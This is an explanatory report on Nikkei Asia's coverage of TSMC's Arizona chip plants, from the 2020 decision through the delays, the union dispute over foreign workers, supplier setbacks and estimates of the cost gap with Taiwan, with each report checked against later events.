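# Cheng Ting-Fang's reporting on TSMC's Arizona chip plants

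## The reporter and the decision to build in Arizona, 2020 to 2021

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. Its customers include Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Most of its factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In May 2020 TSMC announced that it would build one advanced factory in Arizona for about $12 billion. By 2025 the planned investment had grown to $165 billion, according to the German broadcaster DW.

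Cheng Ting-Fang, chief tech correspondent of Nikkei Asia, was covering TSMC's Arizona project before the company announced it. Nikkei Asia, called the Nikkei Asian Review until later in 2020, is the English-language publication of the Japanese media group Nikkei. Cheng has done much of this reporting with a colleague, Lauly Li, and a good part of it draws on the companies that build and supply TSMC's factories.

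### Cheng's beat and her sources

Cheng works mainly from Taipei and covers the chip industry, the wider tech supply chain and the effect of US-China tension on both, according to her speaker biography from the conference organizer Terrapinn (2026). Li has been a tech correspondent at Nikkei since March 2018, according to her biography from the National Press Foundation, a US journalism organization.

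Their prizes are mostly for reporting on supply chains. In 2021 the World Association of News Publishers gave them its Asian gold award for feature writing, for an article on the US campaign to cut China out of the tech supply chain (Nikkei Asia, 2021). In 2022 they won the Hinrich Foundation Award for Distinguished Reporting on Trade with Kim Jaewon, a colleague in South Korea. Peel (2022), in *Nikkei Asia captures international business reporting prize*, lists the three winning articles, which dealt with the parts of the iPhone 13, the industrial gases that chipmakers bought from Russia and Ukraine, and the "resilience myth". In the last article, which bears directly on Arizona, Cheng and Li argued that supply chains are webs of mutual dependence, and that Western governments could not, for now, separate chipmaking from them and bring it home.

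The May 2020 feature *Chip titan TSMC caught in crossfire between US and China* (Cheng and Li, 2020) is a fair sample of how the two work. It opened on a 42-hectare building site in Tainan, Taiwan, where TSMC was preparing to make its newest chips. The first quotation came from an engineer at Fu Tsu Construction, which has built for TSMC since 1990. That October, *Inside the US campaign to cut China out of the tech supply chain* (Cheng and Li, 2020) described a private meeting in Taipei at which US officials asked the managers of an Apple supplier why they were not leaving China faster. Other stories used on-the-record interviews. The source for *Taiwan seals $200m investment by top US chip industry supplier* (Cheng, 2020) was the chief executive of Entegris, a US maker of chip materials whose largest customer is TSMC.

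Suppliers are useful sources because TSMC has to share its schedule with them. Builders need to know when each hall must be ready, toolmakers need delivery dates, and chemical companies need to know how much the factory will use and from which month. If TSMC moves a date, these companies have to change their own hiring and shipping, and they may hear of the change well before TSMC tells its investors.

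They also see only their own part of the project. A contractor whom TSMC tells to slow down may not know whether the cause is a shortage of workers, weak orders from a customer or a negotiation over subsidies. Most also depend on TSMC for future orders, which gives them a reason to stay unnamed and perhaps to stay quiet. A supplier that is losing money in Arizona has a motive to blame conditions there, and one that hopes for government aid benefits from stories about high costs. Readers can't judge the motives of an unnamed source, so the best way to test these stories is usually to compare them with what happened afterwards.

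### How a chip factory comes into being

A chip factory, or fab, makes chips on wafers, thin disks of silicon. Building a fab takes years, and knowing the order of the work helps readers understand news about delays.

1. **Site.** The company chooses land with enough water and electricity and applies for permits.
2. **Shell.** Builders lay the foundations and put up the outer structure.
3. **Cleanroom.** Contractors fit out the nearly dust-free hall in which the production machines will stand, with its lines for gas, chemicals and water.
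4. **Equipment move-in.** The machines enter the finished cleanroom, and technicians connect them. This often happens a year or more before the fab sells any chips.
5. **Qualification.** Engineers run trial wafers and work on the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Customers check that the chips meet their requirements.
6. **Volume production.** The fab delivers regular output to customers.

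Specialist contractors do much of the third step. One is United Integrated Services (UIS), a Taiwanese company that followed TSMC to Phoenix, where its staff spent years in a "trailer city" of mobile offices beside the site. Nikkei Asia's *Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona*, a 2025 photo feature by Cheng, reports that some of the pipes are large enough to walk through and that the position of pipes and machines affects the quality of the chips. The trades also have to work in the right order. A UIS project manager recalled a time when "everyone was yelling at each other" to get their own part done first. Suppliers have to qualify too, and electronics-grade chemicals can need up to 12 months of extra testing.

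Headlines about a fab "opening" can refer to any of the last three steps, which may lie more than a year apart.

Chipmakers name each generation of their technology, or node, in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. In 2020 the newest node was 5nm. TSMC was about to make 5nm chips for that year's iPhones and was developing 3nm and 2nm. "Leading-edge" means the newest nodes in volume production at a given time, so a fab that is leading-edge when a company announces it may no longer be when it opens.

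AI depends on TSMC because Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, has no fabs. TSMC makes the chips for Nvidia's AI servers (Fortune, 2025), and it was already making Nvidia's graphics processors for AI in 2020, at 7nm. After the wafers are finished, advanced packaging joins several chips closely into one unit to form a modern AI chip, and this step has become a bottleneck for Nvidia and others (Nellis and Cherney, Reuters, April 2026). A country that wants to make AI chips at home therefore needs both a fab and a packaging plant.

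### Pressure from Washington in early 2020

US officials first cited concerns about weapons, not AI, as their reason for wanting TSMC to make chips in the US. On January 15, 2020, Nikkei published "Exclusive: Washington pressures TSMC to make chips in US". A footnote in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 4 Taiwan* (2020) credits the story to Lauly Li and Cheng Ting-Fang. The commission, which advises Congress, cited the story as its source that TSMC makes chips for Xilinx, a US company whose components go into F-35 fighter jets.

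Climateer Investing's *As Concern Grows Over China's Invasion Threat To Taiwan* (2020), a blog post published the day after the exclusive, reproduces its opening. US officials wanted military chips to be made on American soil, out of reach of Chinese interference. TSMC had sidestepped such requests before, but was now under pressure to decide, or to offer another secure arrangement, before the US presidential election in November. Li and Cheng quoted a senior Taiwanese official briefed on the approaches, who said that the Americans "don't plan to back off on that". According to Wccftech's *TSMC Faced More Pressure To Relocate Production Inside U.S. Earlier This Month*, the talks included three visits by Ian Steff, an assistant secretary at the US Department of Commerce. On the third, he met TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, and its founder, Morris Chang.

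Tom's Hardware pointed out that Bloomberg had reported similar pressure the previous November, when Liu said the company did not want to make such a move. Li and Cheng added the deadline and an official's account of how firm the demand was. TSMC told Nikkei that it had never ruled out a US fab but had "no concrete plan". Within two days, its chairman had denied being under any pressure, according to Gizchina's *TSMC denies pressure from the U.S. government to set up factories* (2020).

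In March Nikkei reported that TSMC was now actively considering a US plant. Caixin also ran the story, as *TSMC Weighs New U.S. Plant to Respond to Trump Pressure* (2020). It relied on several unnamed people who knew of the plan. Two of them said the plant would make chips more advanced than 5nm, and a source spoke of 2nm. One expected a site on the West Coast. Another said it was "not possible" to be as profitable in the United States unless American customers and state governments paid some of the cost. TSMC's newest plant in Taiwan was to cost more than $24 billion, including research and development. A source said Taiwan was short of land, electricity and water, which gave TSMC a reason apart from politics to look abroad. TSMC's spokesperson, Nina Kao, again said there was no concrete plan.

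The March story was right that TSMC would build in the United States but wrong on two details, since the company chose Arizona, which has no coast, and a 5nm process. Nikkei had warned that the proposal could still change. The remark about profit matched what TSMC would soon ask for in public. In June 2020, Liu told reporters he hoped federal and state governments would make up the difference in running costs between the United States and Taiwan (Barrett, 2021, *Arizona emerges as manufacturing hotspot in U.S. push to insulate semiconductor supply chain from China*). The source may simply have been well informed, but a leak of that kind would also have suited the company.

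### The announcement of May 2020

In the second week of May 2020, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US government was in talks with TSMC and Intel, the largest American chipmaker, about making the country more self-sufficient in chips. IEEE ComSoc's *U.S. government in talks with Intel, TSMC to develop chip 'self-sufficiency'* (2020) also covered the news. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Still Won't Commit to Building a US Fab* reported TSMC's response that it was looking at places outside Taiwan but still had no plans for a new fab. TSMC announced one days later, on May 15.

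The statement from TSMC (2020) set out these terms:

| Item | Plan of May 15, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Technology | 5nm |
| Capacity | 20,000 wafers a month |
| Spending | about $12 billion, from 2021 to 2029 |
| Start of construction | 2021 |
| Start of production | 2024 |
| Direct jobs | more than 1,600 |

TSMC called the Arizona plan an "intention" and tied it to a "mutual understanding and commitment to support" from the federal government and the state. It said US policy would be "crucial to the success of this project". No federal subsidy for the project existed yet. The CHIPS Act, which eventually funded chipmaking in the United States, became law in August 2022.

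The Arizona fab was small by TSMC's standards. *TSMC considering first chip packaging plant in US*, a post by soAsian on the industry forum SemiWiki, cites TSMC's 2021 technology symposium for a total 2020 capacity of more than 12 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers. The Arizona fab was planned to make 240,000 a year, about 2% of that. It would also be less advanced than TSMC's newest plant in Taiwan. TSMC expected to have a 3nm plant running in Tainan in 2022, two years before the first 5nm wafers were due from Arizona. The Tainan plant was to take about two years from groundbreaking to operation, while TSMC allowed about three in Arizona. Even so, TSMC later acknowledged delays to the Arizona project, Nikkei Asia reported.

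TSMC made a second decision on May 15. It stopped taking orders from Huawei, the Chinese telecom group, because the U.S. Department of Commerce had issued a rule that barred companies using American chipmaking technology from supplying Huawei without a license. Huawei's chip design arm accounted for 14% of TSMC's sales in 2019, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Customers in the United States accounted for 60%, so there was little doubt that TSMC would favor the American side if it had to choose.

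It is unclear how far government pressure decided the matter. TSMC has usually said that it builds where its customers want it to. When it enlarged the project in 2025, its chairman, C.C. Wei, repeated that foreign production lines are "always driven by customer demand". Yet in the press release, as DW reported, Wei also credited President Trump's "vision and support" in 2020 for the start in Arizona. This was not an admission of pressure, but it agrees with Li and Cheng's reporting that the administration was involved from the start. Customer demand and government pressure also overlap as explanations. One of Li and Cheng's sources had said in January 2020 that the requests were reaching TSMC through American customers, who were themselves under pressure from the government.

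Phoenix began courting TSMC earlier than the news stories suggest. Its mayor, Kate Gallego, traveled to Taiwan in October 2019 to argue for a factory in her city, Barrett writes. Taiwan's government approved the investment in December 2020, and construction began in 2021. That April, Wei, then chief executive, said that work was on schedule and that TSMC had bought more land, which it might use depending on demand and costs.

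### The suppliers' plans and a possible packaging plant

A fab uses chemicals and gases every day, and in Taiwan their makers are close by. TSMC wanted some suppliers close by in Arizona too. Liu told shareholders in June 2020 that the company might invite suppliers to build near the new plant. The Taipei Times reported that one of them, Taiwan Speciality Chemicals, had an invitation within weeks, though its parent company spoke only of building warehouses. By November, several suppliers had said they intended to follow TSMC, according to Focus Taiwan. Pan and Hsu (2020) reported in *TSMC's supplier to open factory in U.S. to supply planned wafer fab* that Chang Chun, a chemical company, said in December it would look for land in Arizona to make hydrogen peroxide and other fluids for the fab.

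The best-known case is LCY Chemical, which makes the very pure isopropyl alcohol that fabs use for cleaning. Nikkei Asia published *TSMC supplier LCY to build US plant as chip supply chain shifts* on February 9, 2021. LCY's Arizona plant was to start in 2023. Its chief executive, Vincent Liu, told Nikkei Asia that the plant would be the group's largest overseas investment. He said the major economies now regarded chips as "strategic resources" and wanted supply chains closer to home. LCY Group later put the cost at $100 million.

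The Nikkei Asia headline had LCY building the plant, but *GETTING LCY?*, Wiles's article in the Arizona Republic, cited the same report and wrote that the company was "considering" it. The more cautious wording proved more accurate, since LCY later put the project on hold. A supplier planning a plant in early 2021 was relying on TSMC's timetable and had to spend the money years before the fab could buy anything. Investment was also going to Taiwan, where Entegris, an American company, was building the plant that Cheng had written about in December 2020. It was the company's largest investment ever.

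In June 2021 Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC was also considering a packaging plant in the United States. The report was based on three unnamed sources, according to a summary in the Taipei Times. The plant would use TSMC's latest methods for stacking chips with different functions in one package. US officials wanted such a plant because packaging, like wafer production, was concentrated in Asia. Nikkei Asia also reported a plan to raise the Arizona fab's output to 120,000 wafers a month, six times the announced figure. At the time, only four TSMC fabs, all in Taiwan, made more than 100,000 a month.

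One source called the first 20,000 wafers a month "the most certain part", and Nikkei Asia wrote that TSMC did not want to commit itself too early. The reporting correctly indicated that TSMC would pursue chip packaging in Arizona, but TSMC executives did not say until April 2026 that construction of a packaging plant there had begun. TSMC plans to open it by 2029.

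## Missed dates and the dispute over skilled workers, 2022 to early 2024

### The delay report of February 2022

In February 2022 Nikkei Asia reported that the Arizona fab was three to six months behind schedule. TSMC had planned to start moving production machines into the building around September 2022. Several unnamed people who knew of the change said TSMC had since told suppliers to expect the move to start in February or March 2023. Nikkei Asia attributed the delay to labor shortages, waves of Covid-19 and trouble with construction licenses, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics.

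In Taiwan, TSMC usually starts moving equipment into a plant 12 to 15 months after breaking ground. The original plan for Arizona was nearly as fast, allowing 15 months from June 2021, when news reports said the company broke ground, or 17 months from that April, when TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, later said construction began. The new date extended the interval to between 20 and 23 months.

TSMC told Nikkei Asia that its production schedule had not changed, according to techyes' *TSMC’s Arizona fab reportedly runs into construction delays*. Nikkei Asia's sources thought the company could keep to it because the plan included a buffer. Taiwan News reported that full-scale production was due in the first quarter of 2024.

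The delay used up most of that buffer. A fab can take a year to go from move-in to production, so starting move-in in September 2022 would have left TSMC four to six months to spare. With a start in February or March 2023, almost any further problem would push production past the first quarter of 2024.

Hiring was likely to stay difficult too. Intel employed about 12,000 people in Chandler, some 50 kilometers from TSMC's site, and wanted 3,000 more for a $20 billion expansion, so the two companies were competing for workers in a state with very low unemployment. Peter Hanbury, a chip specialist at the consultancy Bain, said that builders in Arizona did not know how TSMC liked to work, and that settling plans with them took longer than in Taiwan. TSMC tried to save time by making some of the structures in Taiwan and shipping them to Arizona, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's US Fab Faces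 Delays From Workforce Shortage and Covid*.

### Permits and the 18,000 rules

Arisa Liu, an analyst at the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, warned in February 2022 that TSMC would have to learn local regulations and apply for "all kinds of licenses", as quoted in AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona chip plant construction delayed by labor shortages, Covid-19 surges*. Two managers at the builder UIS later described this process in Cheng's November 2025 feature for Nikkei Asia. Thomas Liu, a project manager, had expected an inspection of the electricity supply in one small area to take a day, but it took three months. He said his team was not always sure what the officials were looking for, and that the two sides worked out the procedures together. C.M. Lai, who runs UIS in the United States, said the company had also underestimated how much detail American officials expected in the blueprints.

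Part of the trouble was that Phoenix had never had a plant like this. Intel's fabs are nearby but fall under another city's authority. TSMC therefore spent about $35 million on specialists who worked with local officials to draft regulations. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said this produced about 18,000 rules. He had cited the same figures in earlier remarks carried by Business Reporter.

The figure of 18,000 rules is hard to interpret because a "rule" could be a whole regulation or one line in a technical standard. The $35 million in fees hardly mattered, since it was less than 0.1% of TSMC's planned spending in Arizona, which stood at $40 billion at the end of 2022. The waiting probably cost far more, because a delay for one trade holds up the next.

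Outside comparisons suggest that permits were a real obstacle, though Wei and the UIS managers also had an interest in blaming them, because TSMC had missed its dates and the project had hurt UIS's profits. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that permits take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, where the government sets a maximum time for some approvals. According to TrendForce (2024), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that chip plants take longer to build in the United States than anywhere else, and blamed complex regulation. Intel in Ohio and Samsung in Texas had also fallen behind their original targets.

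### The ceremony of December 2022

On December 6, 2022, Cheng reported from Phoenix on a TSMC ceremony marking the arrival of the first machines. President Biden attended, as did the heads of Apple and the chip designers Nvidia and AMD. The ceremony came about three months after TSMC's original date for moving in equipment, but two or three months before the date its suppliers had given Nikkei Asia. The suppliers may still have been right, since a company can hold a ceremony when the first machine arrives and bring in the rest much later. Mark Liu didn't say until July 2023 that the fab was entering the "critical phase" of installing its most advanced equipment.

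TSMC announced a larger project at the ceremony. The first fab would now use N4, the company's 4nm process, instead of 5nm, and would still start production in 2024. A second fab, already under construction, would make 3nm chips from 2026. TSMC put the total investment at about $40 billion and the combined output at more than 600,000 wafers a year, two and a half times the 240,000 in the 2020 plan. The day before the ceremony, Nikkei Asia had reported that Apple and Nvidia would be the plant's first customers. Apple said it would be the biggest customer, according to Fortune (2022).

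Also on the day before, the Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC had run into high costs, a lack of trained staff and unexpected construction snags. The newspaper attributed this to the company, as insideHPC's *TSMC’s $40B US Investment* (2022) noted. TSMC had raised similar concerns in a November letter to the US Department of Commerce, which was going to distribute the CHIPS Act grants, so the company had an incentive to stress its difficulties there. Still, the complaints closely matched what Nikkei Asia's sources had described ten months earlier.

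Morris Chang, TSMC's 91-year-old founder, gave the least festive speech of the day. According to an unofficial transcript in Interconnect's newsletter essay *Globalization is Dead and No One is Listening*, Chang said he had always wanted to build fabs in the United States. He recalled that TSMC built one in Camas, Washington, in the 1990s under the name WaferTech, but ran into problems with costs, people and culture, and his dream became "a nightmare fulfilled". According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC needed four years to get WaferTech running normally, and even then its profit margins were 20% to 25% lower than those on identical products in Taiwan.

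Chang thought TSMC was far better prepared this time. It had hired almost 600 engineers in the United States and sent them to Taiwan for a year to 18 months of training, and about as many Taiwanese engineers had trained alongside them. More than a thousand people would be ready before the fab made any wafers. Chang said Taiwanese chipmakers call the event the first "tool-in", but TSMC had renamed it an opening ceremony because few people elsewhere knew the term. He saw it as "the end of the beginning", with most of the hard work still to come.

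People remembered Chang's remark that "globalization is almost dead." He said the same of free trade and did not expect either to return for a while. Interconnect complained that only Nikkei and a handful of Taiwanese outlets had written about the speech, though Fortune quoted it within two weeks. Nikkei Asia listed its story about the speech among its most-read of 2022. A week after that story, it ran an interview with Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War*, who disagreed that globalization and free trade were almost dead.

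### The labor dispute of 2023

By mid-2023 the shell of the first fab was finished, and TSMC needed people who could install and connect the machines. In late June, Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC and its suppliers planned to bring in more than 500 additional workers from Taiwan temporarily, and that TSMC was asking the US government to speed up their visas. In *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers*, Gordon (2023) reported that a TSMC spokesperson said the final number was undecided. The workers would all hold E-2 visas, a temporary type tied to foreign investment, and their arrival would not affect the 12,000 people already on the site each day.

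On July 20 Mark Liu told investors that the start of production would slip to 2025. In TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), he said there were too few skilled workers with the expertise for "equipment installation in a semiconductor-grade facility", and that technicians from Taiwan would come for a short period to train local workers. He was describing a shortage of specialized skills, but many reports took this as a complaint about American workers in general.

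TSMC had a reasonable case for this, since installation mistakes can affect the chips later. Its Taiwanese contractors had used its construction method for years, while local crews were new to it. The company also told Manufacturing Dive that it planned to include cross-training, so that Arizona would have workers with this experience in the future.

The unions replied that Arizona already had people who could build fabs. Intel has operated in Chandler since the 1980s. Aaron Butler, president of the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, called the plan to bring in more foreign workers a "disgrace". He argued that local workers were experienced and fully qualified, and that TSMC was using a supposed skills gap as an excuse to import cheaper labor, according to FTV News' *TSMC under fire for blaming Arizona delays on skills deficit*. The pipe trades union, Local 469, started a petition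 asking members of Congress to block the foreign workers' visas.

Some of the petition's details were wrong, or at least differed from TSMC's account. 9to5Mac (2023) quoted it as objecting to more than 500 "EB-2" visas, which are for permanent immigrants, not temporary staff. Razdan, in the South China Morning Post, quoted the union as saying TSMC planned to bring more than 800 workers.

Harris, a writer at the American Prospect, a US political magazine, gave a stronger version of the unions' case. Workers at the site had described life-threatening injuries, and some blamed construction setbacks on non-union contractors. Union leaders said an agreement with local labor groups would have helped TSMC find reliable workers, but the company had refused to sign one. Union representatives also argued that people whose visas depend on TSMC or its suppliers are in a poor position to complain about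 conditions.

Luke Kasper, of the sheet metal workers' union, told Harris that TSMC had taken work away from one union contractor without giving a reason. Another contractor had reported seeing Taiwanese workers install ductwork on a machine assigned to a union firm. If so, at least some of the workers brought from Taiwan were doing jobs that local tradespeople regarded as their own. But Kasper was repeating what contractors had told him, and ductwork on a chipmaking machine may require more specialized experience than other ductwork.

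The two sides were partly talking about different things. Arizona could have many capable fab builders but too few free to install TSMC's machines on time, especially with Intel expanding nearby. TSMC may also have made its own recruitment harder. Gordon cited reviews by TSMC employees that described 12-hour days and frequent weekend shifts, and reported clashes between American trainees and TSMC's managers in Taiwan. These complaints came mainly from engineers, not construction workers. But on the construction side, Lai of UIS told Cheng that companies trying to enforce an Asian management style in Arizona were unlikely to succeed.

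Some observers doubted that labor was the whole reason for the delay. Demand for chips was weak in 2023, and TSMC expected its sales to fall about 10%, so it had less need to hurry. Todd Achilles, a former tech executive who studies chip markets, saw the public complaints as "press positioning" while TSMC was seeking government money.

If weak demand caused the delay in Arizona, it might have been expected to slow TSMC's project in Kumamoto, Japan, too. TSMC announced that project in October 2021, well after Arizona, and in July 2023 still expected production there in late 2024. Attention Economy's *Chip Factories* (2023), a blog post that carries a news text on the two projects, contrasted Japan's smooth progress with the problems in Arizona. But the comparison is imperfect, because Kumamoto was to use much older technology, from 12nm to 28nm, and serve different customers.

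The dispute cooled over the following months. In August, Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, announced a voluntary agreement under which TSMC would meet safety requirements above the federal level, with closer state oversight and more training, according to the Taipei Times (2023). That month TSMC and the unions began talks about having the Taiwanese specialists train local workers. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, on a visit to Taipei, declined to back the unions' demand. He told reporters that the law determined who could get a visa and that there was a process for it, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

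On December 6, 2023, a year to the day after the ceremony, the two sides announced a framework agreement. GPEC's *TSMC Arizona, AZBTC agree to workforce partnership* (2023) carries the joint statement. TSMC promised to help develop union training programs and to share its safety audits and incident records. The unions agreed to recruit enough skilled workers for TSMC's contractors. A joint committee would meet every quarter and forecast once a year how many workers the project would need.

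Both sides made concessions. The unions accepted that TSMC or its vendors might need foreign workers "with specialized experience", and the published terms did not limit their number. Brian Harrison, the president of TSMC Arizona, said that union members had "the critical skills necessary" to help complete the two fabs, less than five months after TSMC's chairman had blamed the delay on a shortage of skills.

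The agreement did not settle the visa question for good. In January 2025, NABTU, the national federation of building trades unions, called on the federal government to act. Its *North America's Building Trades Unions Call for Federal Action* (2025) cited news reports that about half of the plant's workers had come from Taiwan. The federation argued that construction workers should come on H-2B visas, which first require a Department of Labor review.

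### The second fab and the record on dates

On January 18, 2024, TSMC postponed the second Arizona fab as well, moving the start of production from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. Mark Liu gave different reasons this time, saying that overseas decisions depended on customers' needs and the level of government subsidy, according to Data Center Knowledge's *TSMC's Second Factory in Arizona Delayed as US Grants Remain in Flux*. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Delays Launch of Arizona Phase 2 Facility* reported that the shell was under construction but that Liu treated the choice of technology for it as undecided. TSMC was still waiting to learn the size of its CHIPS Act grant, so the delay may have been partly a bargaining position. The company denied that it was shifting its expansion from the United States to Japan.

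TSMC now expected the first fab to begin production in the first half of 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Hawkins (2024) reported in *TSMC’s Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan’s in win for U.S. push* that by October 2024 early production in Arizona had a higher yield than comparable plants in Taiwan. Volume production began late that year, ahead of this revised date. Focus Taiwan (2026) described 2025 as the site's first full year of mass production.

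How late the fab was depends on which target you use. In May 2020 TSMC said only that production would start in 2024, and it did. By early 2022 the target was the first quarter of 2024, which the fab missed by at least six months. The building time suggests a similar delay. The fab took about three and a half years to build, and a TSMC spokesperson said in July 2023 that an advanced fab of this size typically takes two and a half to three, according to EMSNow's *TSMC delays US chip fab opening, says US talent is insufficient*.

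Nikkei Asia's February 2022 report was fairly accurate. It correctly identified labor and permits as problems more than a year before TSMC announced a production delay. Its sources were right that the fab would miss its September 2022 move-in date, but they were too optimistic about the buffer.

| When | Who gave the date | Date for the first fab | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | TSMC | Production in 2024 | Met, late in the year |
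| February 2022 | Unnamed sources, in Nikkei Asia | Equipment move-in in February or March 2023, not September 2022 | TSMC held its move-in ceremony in December 2022 |
| February 2022 | TSMC, as reported by Taiwan News | Full-scale production in the first quarter of 2024 | Missed by at least six months |
| December 2022 | TSMC | 4nm production in 2024 | Met, late in the year |
| July 2023 | TSMC | 4nm production in 2025 | Volume production began in late 2024 |
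| January 2024 | TSMC, as reported by the Taipei Times | Production in the first half of 2025 | Volume production began in late 2024 |

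## The cost gap with Taiwan and the federal subsidy

### "The resilience myth"

In July 2022, while Congress was voting on the CHIPS Act, Nikkei Asia published "The resilience myth", an investigation into governments' efforts to bring chipmaking home. Its reporters had interviewed more than two dozen senior executives in the United States, Europe, Taiwan and Japan over five months. "The resilience myth" concluded that the new subsidies "touch only the visible end" of the supply chain. Every fab depends on suppliers of hundreds of chemicals, gases, parts and machines, and no country has all of them.

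Even TSMC was struggling to get what it had ordered. In March 2022 its head of supply chain management, JK Lin, took a team to the United States to find out why machines were taking up to 18 months to arrive. A second team went to Japan in June, where suppliers said they might miss even their extended delivery dates. One supplier, Screen, which makes wafer-cleaning machines, couldn't get enough valves, tubes, pumps and plastic containers. An executive at a Taiwanese supplier described ordering 100 pieces and finding 10 in the box.

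Nikkei Asia traced the supply chain for valves and tubes that carry corrosive chemicals back to the raw mineral. These parts have to be made of fluoropolymers, plastics that do not contaminate what flows through them. Chemours of the United States and Daikin of Japan are the only suppliers of one of these plastics, PFA. The raw material is fluorspar, and China produces nearly 60% of the world's output.

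Other inputs have equally few sources. Luxembourg's Rotarex has close to 80% of the market for the valves on ultrapure gas cylinders, and some executives thought a newcomer would need 10 to 20 years to pass all the tests. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it relies on Germany's Zeiss for their mirrors. Several executives said that developing a second source for the mirrors would take at least five to ten years. The consultancy BCG counted at least 50 points in the supply chain where one country or region provides 65% or more of an item. JT Hsu, who leads BCG's work on semiconductors, called full self-reliance unrealistic. He preferred spare capacity to absorb shocks, according to *Fatal Flaws in the Push to Secure Chip Supply Chains*.

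A fab can't simply switch to a local chemical company, because its chemicals must be pure to about one part per trillion. An executive at Daikin said chemical plants take even longer to build than fabs, since they need extensive environmental assessments. China had been trying to build up its chip industry since 2014, with two state funds worth a total of 343 billion yuan, but its chip production had risen only from 12.7% to 16.7% of domestic needs in a decade.

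Some of the shortages were specific to 2022, when the pandemic and the war in Ukraine were disrupting trade, but the dependence on a few suppliers is more lasting. Nikkei Asia also suggested that many of the subsidized fabs might end up idle, but this has not happened for leading-edge chips. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, by then chairman as well as chief executive, described the gap between demand and supply as "very big".

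A fab can also be useful without making its country self-sufficient. If a blockade cut off Taiwan, the Arizona fab could keep running on chemicals from Japan or the United States. Its production would be at risk only if it needed something supplied solely from Taiwan. There was at least one such case in late 2025. Nikkei Asia reported then that Kuang Ming Enterprise, the only supplier of sulfuric acid for TSMC's most advanced chips, had no plant in Arizona and was storing its acid in another supplier's warehouses there.

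### Suppliers put their plans on hold

On March 19, 2024, Nikkei Asia reported that at least five chemical makers had slowed their expansion in the United States. TrendForce's *TSMC Supply Chain Delays US Fab Setup* (2024) summarizes the report. Solvay, a Belgian maker of very pure hydrogen peroxide, had postponed its Arizona plant because of the cost and fears that TSMC and Intel would take longer than planned. Chang Chun had made its plant much smaller after costs were several times higher than expected. LCY had also slowed its expansion. Topco Scientific, a distributor that had already bought land in Arizona, was rescheduling its warehouse. Some companies had no date for resuming work.

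The suppliers blamed construction costs, a shortage of workers and the slow progress of the fabs. A chemical plant that opens before the fab it serves has no customer, so suppliers wait when a fab is late. The fab then has to import its chemicals, which makes it more expensive to run. Cliff Hou, TSMC's co-chief operating officer, said the company can get anything it needs within an hour in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues cited industry data showing that most of TSMC's raw material suppliers still had no facilities in Arizona in December 2025.

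Nikkei Asia's story appeared while the industry was waiting for CHIPS Act money, so the suppliers had a reason to stress their difficulties. But Nikkei Asia later wrote that the builders UIS and Marketech "took significant hits to their profit" over several years. Some of the chemical projects resumed in 2025.

### Who pays for the higher costs

TSMC has told shareholders that it can absorb the higher costs of its overseas fabs and still earn a healthy return. It does this partly by charging customers more. Nikkei Asia's November 2025 feature cited sources who said TSMC would raise prices from 2026 for technologies more advanced than 5nm, mainly to cover the cost of expanding abroad.

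In July 2026, Nikkei Asia reported a second round of price increases, with base prices to rise by 5% to 10% at the start of 2027, according to The Standard's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10 percent in 2027*. The reasons were the cost of materials, equipment and overseas plants. Some customers could pay up to 25% more, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*. TSMC told Reuters that it does not comment on pricing. In *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027*, Sohail (2026) quoted a company spokesperson who called its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic".

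Judging by TSMC's accounts, overseas plants seem to explain only part of the price rise. The company expects expanding its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. Three percent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 is about $1.2 billion, which a price rise of about 3% would cover. Its gross margin was 67.7% even with the overseas fabs included. Strong demand for AI chips probably made it easier to raise prices, although Wei said he didn't want to squeeze customers out of the market.

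### Three estimates of the cost gap

The best-known estimates of the cost gap range from under 10% to 400%, largely because they measure different things.

TSMC's figure of "four to five times" covers only construction. On an earnings call in January 2023, its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, declined to give an overall cost gap but said the main cause was "the construction cost of building and facilities", which could be four to five times as high in the United States as in Taiwan. Xu quotes his answer in full in *How Much Does Deglobalization Cost*. Huang gave the same ratio to CNBC in July 2026, according to TrendForce. A Wccftech headline that month wrongly applied it to the cost of whole fabs, most of which is machines. On the 2023 call, the analyst Rolf Bulk asked how much TSMC would spend on construction and how much on equipment, according to Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor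 Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*.

On a Brookings Institution podcast in April 2022, Morris Chang estimated that making chips in the US costs about 50% more than in Taiwan. He based this on experience at WaferTech, TSMC's older plant in Washington State. He said TSMC had expected costs there to be close to Taiwan's, and called that expectation "extremely naive". His estimate roughly fits the 20% to 25% gap in profit margins between WaferTech and TSMC's Taiwan plants. If a chip sells for $100 and costs $50 to make in Taiwan, a 50% higher cost reduces the margin from 50% to 25%. But WaferTech is a small plant with old technology, so it is a weak guide to costs at a large, highly automated fab.

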